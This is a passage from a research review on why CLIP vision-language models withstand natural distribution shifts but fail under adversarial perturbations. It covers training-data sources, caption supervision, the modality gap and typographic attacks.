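High-dimensional class regions may even help with ordinary accuracy. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used a different method to measure the dimension of these regions. They took a training image of another class, allowed it to change only within a random flat slice of image space, and looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions in which they could reach a 50% probability for the target class. The fewer dimensions the slice needed, the more the region had.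 For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the regions had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 possible dimensions.

In these experiments, higher dimension was associated with better performance. The dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and fell when networks were trained on random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions also lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise and 15 common corruptions. The one exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

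This appears to conflict with the later finding that robust networks have lower-dimensional sets. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies, but the 2022 study measured average accuracy under random or fixed distortions, while the 2026 study measured accuracy under attack. An image in a region that extends in almost every direction has room to change at random and keep its class. If the regions of other classes extend just as widely, a directed search will still find one of them nearby. Neither study tested this explanation on CLIP, and the two measures of dimension may not rank the same networks in the same order.

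## Training data as the source of CLIP's natural robustness

CLIP and ImageNet classifiers share the geometry that leaves worst-case errors close to most pictures, so it cannot explain why CLIP recognises so many more renditions. CLIP also differs from those classifiers in its training images and training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested these differences separately and concluded that CLIP's effective robustness comes almost entirely from its training images.

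### Five candidate causes

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet training in five ways that might affect its robustness. Its training set is larger, and the images come from a different source. It learns from captions, classifies with text prompts, and uses a contrastive loss based on matching images with their captions. Radford and colleagues had already found that network size and architecture made little difference to effective robustness.

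Fang and colleagues cited earlier work, including Taori and colleagues, to rule out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness. When researchers train a model on a random part of a dataset, its accuracy falls on both ImageNet and the shifted test set, but the model stays on the same line relating the two accuracies. CLIP's 400 million training images therefore help to explain its accuracy, but not its position above the line for ImageNet models.

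To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where photographers had added titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered this text for 463,622 training images, over a third of the total, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once as CLIP's image encoder with the captions and once as an ordinary classifier with the labels.

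The caption-trained and label-trained models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Replacing the captions with templates such as "A photo of a {label}" did not raise effective robustness either.

The next experiment removed the language model but kept a more varied source of images. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained by SimCLR on only the images from YFCC-15M, the set of captioned Flickr photographs. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.69 million images whose text named exactly one class. Finally, they fine-tuned the network as a classifier, using these names as ordinary labels.

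| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels matched from captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models had similar effective robustness and were above the ImageNet line. The second model's labels came from text, but it had no text encoder and used labels for only 11.4% of the images.

To test prompts, the team tried over a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms on a trained CLIP model. Some templates consisted of random words. A few combinations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate.

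Random guessing has the same effect. A model on the earlier illustrative line scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% under shift. If it guesses on half the images, its scores fall to about 38.2% and 32.2%. The line predicts 25.8% under shift at 38.2% on ImageNet, so $\rho$ rises from 0 to 6.4 points even though the model is less accurate on both test sets.

Finally, Fang and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet with image-only contrastive methods, including a later version of SimCLR. These models had little or no effective robustness.

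### The argument and its weak point

The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The candidate causes cover every important difference between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers.
2. Changing any of them except the source of the images leaves effective robustness roughly where it was.
3. Changing the source from ImageNet to YFCC raises it, with or without a language model.
4. These findings, from models trained on at most 15 million images, also hold for OpenAI's models.

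The experiments behind the second premise mostly changed one factor at a time, so they could have missed an interaction between factors. For example, captions might add little to ImageNet's photographs, which annotators had already sorted by their main object, but more to varied web images. The YFCC comparison is evidence against a large effect of this kind, at least on Flickr photographs.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The best model trained on the captions in ImageNet-Captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, where OpenAI's best CLIP model scores 60.2%.

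An effect as large as CLIP's would have been detectable despite the low accuracy. At equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP leads the ResNet-101 on sketches by 1.50 on the logit scale. The same lead would raise a score of 2.7% to about 11%, a difference that is easy to detect with 50,000 test images. But the experiment cannot show whether captions help only after a model has trained on far more images.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) defend using small models by pointing out that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's, and that in earlier work even 1% of a dataset was enough to reveal its trend. If caption-trained and label-trained models both stay on their trend lines as they grow, lines that coincide at low accuracy should still coincide at high accuracy.

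This makes the fourth premise plausible, but a decisive test would require training a label-based classifier on OpenAI's 400 million images, which remain unreleased. The argument that captions also help directly relies on other experiments.

### Different sources give different robustness

Fang and colleagues compared only two sources of images. Nguyen and colleagues compared six: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two broad collections drawn from web pages, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each source.

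No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources followed the same line. These results suggest that each source helps with particular kinds of image, because a general benefit from web data would have favoured the same sources on every test.

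Models trained on equal parts of Flickr and LAION data had effective robustness between that of models trained on either source alone, whether the mix totaled 15 million pairs or all 30 million. As the share of one source increased, effective robustness moved smoothly toward that of models trained only on that source.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified classifier for two classes. Each source of images has a direction that separates the classes, plus random noise. Let $\theta$ be this direction in the training data, $\theta_1$ the direction on ImageNet and $\theta_2$ the direction on the shifted test set. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how clearly each test set separates the classes relative to its noise. For large datasets with many input dimensions,

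$$
\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)=c\,r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta),\qquad
\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=c\,r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta).
$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The factor $c$ depends on the amount and clarity of the training data and on the training algorithm. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the slope of the robustness line:

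$$
\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)}
=\frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)} .
$$

The factor $c$ cancels, so more data from the same source moves a model along its line without changing the slope. Changing the slope requires a different source, with a different $\theta$.

Suppose that photographs and sketches are equally clear but their directions are 60 degrees apart. Training on photographs gives a slope of $\cos 60^\circ/\cos 0^\circ=0.5$, so a model with 84.1% accuracy on photographs gets 69.1% on sketches. An equal mixture of the two points halfway between their directions. This gives a slope of $\cos 30^\circ/\cos 30^\circ=1$, so a model with 84.1% on photographs also gets 84.1% on sketches. Training on sketches alone would give a slope of 2, so the mixture is more robust than photographs alone and less robust than sketches alone.

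The same model may explain part of LAION's robustness. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, filtering data with a more robust model makes the resulting classifier more robust on average. They did not compare training on the filtered data with training on the unfiltered web pages, so it is uncertain how much of LAION's robustness comes from the filter.

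### Removing images that resemble the test sets

CLIP might look robust because its web training data contains the test images or near copies of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on the sketches least similar to any LAION image and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

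The team tested whether such images caused CLIP's robustness by removing them and training again. They began with 200 million LAION images, after discarding repeats within the dataset, and added ImageNet's training images. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity of test image $t$ to training image $x$, measured as the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. They removed $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

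$$
s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).
$$

After this step, no remaining LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. The team then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on each pruned set.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
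| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% when trained without the closest images, keeping about 85% of its lead over such a model. Near-duplicates contributed to CLIP's score, but most of its robustness did not depend on them.

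Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP learns more general features from large and varied data. They also acknowledged that CLIP might have learned to recognise dogs from photographs and to interpret sketches from drawings of other things, because the pruning removed the dog sketches that most resembled the test images but left sketches of other animals and objects.

### Removing renditions altogether

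In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later removed the test set's whole style from the training data. They distinguish copies of test images from domain contamination, where the training data includes images in the same style as a supposedly unfamiliar test set. For example, a training set with no copies of the test sketches can still contain millions of other sketches.

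To separate the styles, the team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. They classed pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed or unclear cases as a third group. They trained classifiers on these labels and kept only images that met a confidence threshold set for 98% precision on a validation set. This left 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions out of 200 million LAION images. Clear renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images but only 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

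Some supposed renditions in the test sets were photographs, so the team also used the same classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from ImageNet's variants and from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. They then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on several sets of 57 million images.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
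| Random LAION sample | 36.99% | 39.58% |

These figures are averages over five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. Removing renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not reduce it on natural images. Putting some renditions back restored accuracy on them. The random sample probably contained only 4.5 to 8 million renditions, so a modest share was enough.

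On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION samples, and this ratio was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the pattern to continue with larger training sets but could not test this because their filter left too few images.

The classifiers set aside 64% of LAION as unclear, and the team did not match the objects shown in natural images and renditions, so some of the difference could come from the choice of objects. That choice is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because replacing fewer than a quarter of the images with renditions more than doubled the score on renditions and barely changed the score on natural images.

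The new classifiers also explain why pruning near-duplicates had so little effect. The dataset pruned in 2023 against all six tests still contained at least 11 million clear renditions. CLIP's advantage did not depend on near copies of the test sketches, but most of it disappeared when the training data contained no other renditions either.

### What CLIP can still generalise

CLIP's accuracy of 17.81% on renditions is low but well above random guessing, which would give at most 0.5% on any of these test sets. Natural images therefore teach CLIP something that helps it classify renditions. The more natural images the training set contained, the fewer renditions CLIP had to train on to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

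In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar style. They trained CLIP on photographs of every class, then added different sets of pictures from DomainNet. They tested it on sketches of held-out classes, with all of DomainNet's classes as possible answers.

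| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles helped CLIP recognize sketches even when it had seen almost none. This closed 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and full training. Adding sketches of objects outside DomainNet increased this to 70%.

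Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help, although they showed CLIP the right style. The team suspected that CLIP had learned to associate sketches with those few classes, which were wrong answers in the test. Sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy.

Kempf and colleagues argue that the same ability could explain the 2023 pruning result. The pruned LAION data still contained photographs of the test objects and sketches of many other things, much like the training set of the model that scored 36.9%. This explanation fits both studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, although Kempf and colleagues used smaller datasets and say they cannot rule out other factors.

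The ability has limits. On Quickdraw, DomainNet's set of very simple line drawings, one CLIP model scored 50.7% on classes it had seen drawn this way but only 1.7% on classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues attribute the gap to CLIP processing these drawings too separately from other styles.

Renditions do not explain all of CLIP's natural robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from LAION to create LAION-Natural. Models trained on it matched the effective robustness of models trained on ordinary LAION data on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs. Robustness on these test sets may come from the variety of photographs on the web, but nobody has tested this by removing unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from LAION.

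Later comparisons suggest that the choice of images matters as well as their number. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) supports the CounterAnimal finding that CLIP models trained on DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds, but reports that a larger model is not always more robust. A version of DINOv2, which learned from curated images without captions, was the most robust of the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. Two SigLIP models were nearly as robust but used about 155 times as much training data. These models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

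Researchers disagree somewhat about the role of architecture. *CLIMP* (2026) describes image-text models whose image encoder is a Mamba network instead of a Transformer. The better of two versions averaged 35.2% accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, 2.0 points above the best Transformer in the comparison. On one variant, ImageNet-O, both versions also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. *CLIMP* presents this as evidence that architecture can outweigh the scale of the data. But these are raw accuracies, so they may partly reflect better classifiers overall. Even if architecture can outweigh the number of training images, this would not conflict with Fang and colleagues' claim, which is about where the images come from.

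### The coverage account

These findings suggest that CLIP does well on the kinds of images its training data covers. Web data contains many sketches and paintings but no perturbations optimised against CLIP, which may explain why CLIP resists natural distribution shift but fails under adversarial perturbation.

An attacker can compute those perturbations only after training. Let $w(D)$ be the model's weights after training on dataset $D$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for

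$$
\delta^*=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ 
\mathcal{L}\big(x+\delta,\,y;\,w(D)\big).
$$

Unlike a sketch of a dog, which is the same image for every model, the perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on the model's weights, which depend on the training data $D$. If someone adds the perturbed images to $D$ and trains again, the weights change and the attacker can compute new perturbations. A fixed dataset therefore cannot contain in advance the perturbations that an attacker will find against the model trained on it.

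In the RoZ benchmark, adversarial perturbations computed on a ResNet-152 barely changed the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32, while those computed on CLIP itself reduced it to 0.0%. So even if the web had contained many images altered to fool other networks, few would have resembled the ones that fool CLIP.

The strongest evidence that CLIP's natural robustness comes from its training data is the LAION-Natural result, in which removing renditions from the training data removed most of the advantage on renditions. CLIP's poor results on Stylized ImageNet also fit this explanation, if computer-stylised photographs are rare online. CLIP also loses effective robustness when researchers fit a new classifier to its features, as the explanation predicts, since that classifier learns only from ImageNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a similar effect across 33 datasets. After fine-tuning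 on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the datasets least like ImageNet, and the paper describes this as consistent with domain contamination.

Coverage explains some other results less well. LAION contains images with distortions like those in ImageNet-C, yet CLIP is no more robust to these distortions than comparable ImageNet classifiers. CLIP's input normalisation may be part of the reason, and some distorted images in the training data may not be enough to make a model robust to them.

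The best models matched or beat people on the distortions in LAION-C, which were probably absent from their training data. Li and colleagues measured how far each test set's image features lay from LAION's, and the distance was about 70 for LAION-C, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. Training data coverage alone does not predict the models' performance on LAION-C, or the 30.1% that Kempf and colleagues obtained on sketches by training on other styles. Models must also learn features that work on kinds of images missing from their training data.

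The adversarial half of the account has less direct support, because Fang and colleagues studied only natural shifts. Larger CLIP models trained on newer web data still fall to 0.0% accuracy under attack, as the account predicts, but almost any undefended model would too.

Adversarial accuracy falls to zero partly because the attacker searches for the worst image in each perturbation ball. Lack of training coverage alone does not explain a fall that large, since CLIP kept 17.81% accuracy on renditions after training on almost none.

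The account also leaves open whether ordinary images could produce a robust model. People recognise slightly altered pictures without having practised on perturbations, and a network might in principle learn to do the same. The dependence of perturbations on the model means only that web data cannot supply examples of them beforehand, as it does for sketches. Adversarial training supplies such examples by computing new perturbations as the weights change, so it tests the account more directly.

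## What language supervision does and does not contribute

The text that came with CLIP's training images could affect its robustness in three ways. Captions make it easier to collect a large and varied set of images. The image encoder might also learn better features from captions than from class labels on the same images. At test time, the text embeddings of the class names determine the boundaries between classes.

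Captions make varied data easy to collect. Radford and colleagues could gather CLIP's training images from the web without having people label them. But captions are poor labels, so the training method has to tolerate errors. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) tried to label photographs of 100 kinds of object by searching the captions for class names. Their best method correctly labeled fewer than 10% of the images from OpenImages, a large collection of Flickr photographs. An ordinary classifier learned nothing from these labels, while a CLIP model trained on the captions reached about 20% accuracy.

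### The same images with captions or labels

It is harder to settle whether captions also improve the features. Feuer and colleagues compared a CLIP model trained on captions with an ordinary classifier that had the same ResNet-50 image encoder. The classifier learned from human labels where they existed and otherwise from class names found in captions.

Both started with about 124,000 captioned photographs of 100 ImageNet classes. The team then added images from other sources and measured average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

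| Training images | CLIP, ordinary photographs | CLIP, under shift | Classifier, ordinary photographs | Classifier, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 57.4% | 21.7% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
| With LAION images of these classes | 58.3% | 31.7% | 81.1% | 43.8% |
| With LAION and OpenImages | 53.0% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 54.6% |
| With 3.9 million YFCC images of all 1,000 classes | 69.8% | 32.7% | 55.3% | 17.9% |

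Adding LAION images raised accuracy under shift by 10.0 points for CLIP, which used the text as captions, and by 10.5 points for the classifier, which used the text only to derive labels. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. The similar gains support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that robustness comes from the images.

The classifier was also far more accurate on ordinary photographs, so its higher scores in the first three rows do not show that labels produce more robust features. Language supervision also influenced the LAION images, because the CLIP filter used to build LAION probably made the labels more accurate.

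The last row shows an advantage of captions. Most of the added YFCC images were of objects outside the 100 test classes, and adding them improved CLIP on both measures but made the classifier much worse.

CLIP also seems to learn about the test classes from words that do not name them. When Feuer and colleagues removed every word from the training captions except the class names and the prompt words, CLIP's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% on ordinary photographs and from 21.7% to 17.7% under shift. The ratio of the two scores hardly changed, so the other words made CLIP more accurate but not clearly more robust relative to its accuracy.

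Another experiment kept the number of images roughly constant and used all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Training on YFCC | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2 million random images | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| CLIP, 2.2 million images with a class name in the caption | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Classifier, the same 2.2 million images | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Choosing images by their captions doubled CLIP's accuracy under shift. Feuer and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly as a way to filter the data.

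The remaining difference between CLIP and the classifier is small. CLIP scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% under shift. If ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift rise by the same amount on the logit scale, the classifier would score 9.4% under shift at CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Learning from captions with a contrastive loss may therefore have added about 1.4 points of robustness.

In larger comparisons, the classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP when both were trained on LAION, but always less robust when both were trained on YFCC. Fang and colleagues had found almost no difference on YFCC, perhaps because their text-free model was first trained on all the YFCC images with SimCLR. On ImageNet-A, Feuer and colleagues' classifiers did worse than CLIP whatever the training data. These results qualify the data-based explanation, because the training method affects how much robustness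 a model gets from the same source of images.

Image encoders can be accurate under distribution shift without training on captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one such encoder, which improves on its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10% on ImageNet-R, 6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 13% on ObjectNet. It classifies images about as well as caption-trained models. These models were trained on different images, so captions could still help when the training images are the same.

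### When captions should help

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that diverse images cannot be the only cause of CLIP's robustness. It proves that captions can make a simplified CLIP, with linear encoders and a linear contrastive loss, rely less on misleading cues.

One example is a set of cow photographs, nearly all with the cow standing on grass. The grass looks much the same in each picture, while the cows vary in shape and colour. In the mathematical version, an image belongs to class $y=1$ or $y=-1$ and has two features. The object feature $z_{\text{core}}$ has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ has mean $a$, which is also 1 or −1, and a much smaller variance. In training, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ close to 1, but at test time the two are unrelated.

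If the captions describe both features fully, the similarity between an image and the prompt for class $y'$ is approximately

$$
y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)z_{\text{spu}}\right].
$$

The background gets a weight close to 1, while the object gets $1+\sigma^2$. The object's variation adds weight because the contrastive loss also trains the model to tell one cow's caption from another's, and the grass helps little with that.

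With $\sigma=1$, the object counts twice as much as the background. For an image with the wrong background, say $y=1$ and $a=-1$, the score for the correct class averages $2-1=1$ with a standard deviation of about 2, so the model classifies about 69% of such images correctly. Its accuracy over all test images is at least 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. A linear classifier trained on labels correctly classifies at most a third of the images with the wrong background and at most two thirds of all test images.

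The benefit depends on what the captions describe. If they mention only a cow and grass, and don't describe the cow's appearance, the extra weight $\sigma^2$ disappears. The two features then cancel on images with the wrong background, and accuracy there falls to 50%.

Captions can also help by describing things other than the main object. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, but a caption for a picture of a wolf might mention a bare tree behind it. A contrastive model can learn from this that trees don't always have green leaves, while a classifier that receives only the label "wolf" cannot.

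Xue and colleagues prove that this can give perfect accuracy under shift, but the guarantee may require very many classes. In one of their examples, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and features of other classes appear at a third of their normal strength. Training on labels gives at most 60% accuracy in this case. Their theorem guarantees 100% for contrastive training only with more than 3,584 classes.

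The evidence from real images is more limited. Xue and colleagues used two sets of captioned photographs to train small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, then tested them on six variants of ImageNet. At equal accuracy on ordinary images, contrastive training gave better results under shift than label training, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced the advantage. But the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary images, so both kinds of model had similar accuracy under shift. Because the encoders were frozen, this comparison provides little evidence about features learned from scratch.

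In a separate test with encoders trained from scratch, the team stopped the loss from contrasting images and captions of the same class. Robustness fell, as the theory predicts.

These results contradict the claim that captions contribute nothing, but the data could still have the larger effect. Fang and colleagues used Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which probably contain little about how each object looks, so the theory would predict little benefit from them.

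The theorems also address misleading cues rather than styles missing from training. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from the training data, their CLIP models lost most of their advantage on renditions, even though the models still learned from captions. Contrastive training does not always overcome misleading cues either. In the CounterAnimal paper, Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that a linear CLIP relies on the background if the background signal is strong enough. Whether this proof or the earlier theorems better describe a real dataset depends on how strong that signal is and how much of the object's variation the captions mention.

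### Text embeddings as the classifier

Zero-shot CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the text embedding for each class, so the boundary between two classes is flat in embedding space and its direction depends only on the text. This is why Radford and colleagues could remove most of CLIP's effective robustness by fitting a new classifier to ImageNet without changing the image encoder.

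The text embeddings help because they carry over what CLIP learned from web data without adapting to ImageNet. A classifier that does not come from text can also have this advantage, as Fang and colleagues' SimCLR model does.

Depending on text also makes CLIP sensitive to prompt wording. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay et al., 2026) reports that changing the prompt template can lower accuracy by more than 6%. In one example, CLIP correctly labels a picture of a dog with the template "a photo of a" but labels it "frog" with "photograph of the", because the new wording moves the boundary between the two classes.

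### Encoders trained without text

If learning from language made CLIP vulnerable to small perturbations, encoders trained without text should resist them better. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) connected four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna 7B, and attacked the resulting systems on 1,000 examples per task.

CLIP and SigLIP learned from image-text pairs, DINOv2 from images alone, and the fourth encoder from ImageNet labels. The results below are for ε = 8/255. The team ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The caption score is again CIDEr.

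| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, FGSM | Captions, APGD | Questions, clean | Questions, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 73.9% | 27.6% |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 94.1 | 7.3 | 74.5% | 30.4% |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 2.1 | 64.8% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet labels | 101.6 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 68.4% | 20.8% |

All four systems collapsed under APGD, and those whose encoders were trained without captions did slightly worse. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP resist the weaker FGSM attack better because they were trained on a wider range of images, but most of the difference between CLIP and DINOv2 exists before the attack. Under FGSM, CLIP keeps 81% of its caption score and DINOv2 keeps 78%.

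These attacks are weaker than the ones that reduced CLIP's classification accuracy to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues lowered the caption score of a similar CLIP-based system further with perturbations a quarter as large. The scores that remain under APGD are therefore probably due more to the limits of the attack than to any resistance in the encoders. A language model can also guess some answers without a usable image, which may explain much of the remaining score on the questions.

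Every system in this comparison still contains a language model, which could also cause its failures. Attacking the encoder by itself rules out that explanation. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes perturbations that disrupt DINOv2's features as much as possible, without using text or a particular task, and finds the model "extremely vulnerable" to them.

Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, also show a difference between the two kinds of robustness. According to research cited in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), several of them withstand image corruptions better than ordinary classifiers do, but one, DINO, is no more secure than those classifiers against adversarial attacks.

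Models can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial attacks without language supervision. Language supervision could still make them more vulnerable, since CLIP was fooled by smaller perturbations than matching ImageNet classifiers were in the RoZ benchmark, but those models also differed in training data and accuracy.

### The modality gap

Another proposed cause, specific to models that combine images and text, is the modality gap. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, and *FoCLIP* (2025) cites studies that describe this separation as a very likely source of CLIP's vulnerability.

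The gap can persist even though training is supposed to bring matching images and captions together, because the contrastive loss depends on relative similarity. Each caption must be closer to its own image than to the others, but need not be close in absolute terms. If every similarity in a batch rises by the same amount, the numerator and denominator of each fraction in the loss grow by the same factor, and the loss does not change.

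Chowers and colleagues explain why training leaves the gap in place. Before training, the encoders put images in one tight cluster and texts in another, far away. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ that of its caption. Up to a constant factor, a training step moves the caption by

$$
(u_i-v_i)-\sum_k q_{ki}(u_k-v_i).
$$

The first term pulls the caption towards its own image, and the sum pushes it away from images in general. The weight $q_{ki}$ is the average of the probability of choosing caption $i$ for image $k$ and the probability of choosing image $k$ for caption $i$.

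Early in training, captions that lie closer to the images than the average caption receive more total weight, so the push is stronger than the pull and they move back. Captions further away move closer. Soon all captions have nearly the same position along the direction of the gap, and so do all images. If these positions are $b$ for captions and $a$ for images, the movement along the gap becomes

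$$
(a-b)\left(1-\sum_k q_{ki}\right),
$$

which is zero when the weights sum to 1. Chowers and colleagues found that this is approximately true late in simulated training. The embeddings then keep adjusting in other directions, and the gap remains.

The team also proved that a smaller gap makes answers more stable when noise disturbs the text embeddings. Consider two classes, and let $w$ be the difference between their text embeddings. Measure the position $u$ of an image from the midpoint between the texts, so that the sign of $w\cdot u$ decides the class. Random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate of the text embeddings changes this score by a typical amount of

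$$
\sqrt{2}\,s\,\|u\| .
$$

The gap is nearly perpendicular to $w$. Moving the texts towards the images along the gap therefore shortens $u$ but leaves $w\cdot u$ unchanged.

For example, if the image is at distance 1 from the midpoint, with a component of 0.8 along the gap, closing the gap leaves a distance of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, so the effect of the noise falls by 40%. If the original score was one noise standard deviation from the boundary, the chance of keeping the same answer rises from 84% to 95%.

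Chowers and colleagues compute the vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, remove any part that would change the differences between texts, and shift all text embeddings by what remains. They then add Gaussian noise to the text embeddings 100 times and count how often the answer stays the same. Their curves show stability rising steadily as the gap closes for every model and task tested, while clean accuracy stays the same. Closing the gap also improved stability when they rounded the embeddings to save storage.

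However, random noise in the embedding mainly tests whether the text boundary is stable, while an attacker chooses pixel changes that move the image's embedding across that boundary.

The proof that clean accuracy stays the same also implies that the shift cannot stop such an attack. If the shift is exactly perpendicular to the differences between text embeddings, every image keeps its predicted class, including adversarial ones. Closing CLIP's gap this way after training therefore leaves its robust accuracy unchanged, though training a model without a gap could have other effects. DINOv2 also fails under attack, although it has no text embeddings and so no modality gap.

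### Typographic attacks

Learning from captions creates one weakness, because it also teaches CLIP to read words in images. A typographic attack exploits this by putting a misleading word in the picture. In March 2021, OpenAI showed that CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod if the apple had a note with the word "iPod" on it.

Two days later, Fort tested such labels in *Pixels still beat text* by pasting handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. With the correct name on each of 10,000 pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A wrong name could change CLIP's answer to the class written on the label.

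Written labels did not protect CLIP from pixel perturbations. In one example, CLIP classified a bird labeled "deer" as a deer, and a small perturbation then made CLIP classify it as an automobile with 98% confidence. Even a correct label could not prevent such changes. Fort gives individual examples rather than an overall success rate, but they show that a perturbation can override both the object and the written word.

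Fort also limited the perturbation to part of the picture. When only pixels outside the label could change, CLIP still answered "automobile" with 96% confidence, which suggests that a perturbation can override the written word without altering it. When only the label's pixels could change, the attack often failed, perhaps because the label covered a small area.

Researchers have since traced much of the typographic weakness to particular parts of the image encoder. Each layer of a Vision Transformer has several attention heads, which pass information between image patches and a summary called the class token. The final state of this token becomes the image embedding.

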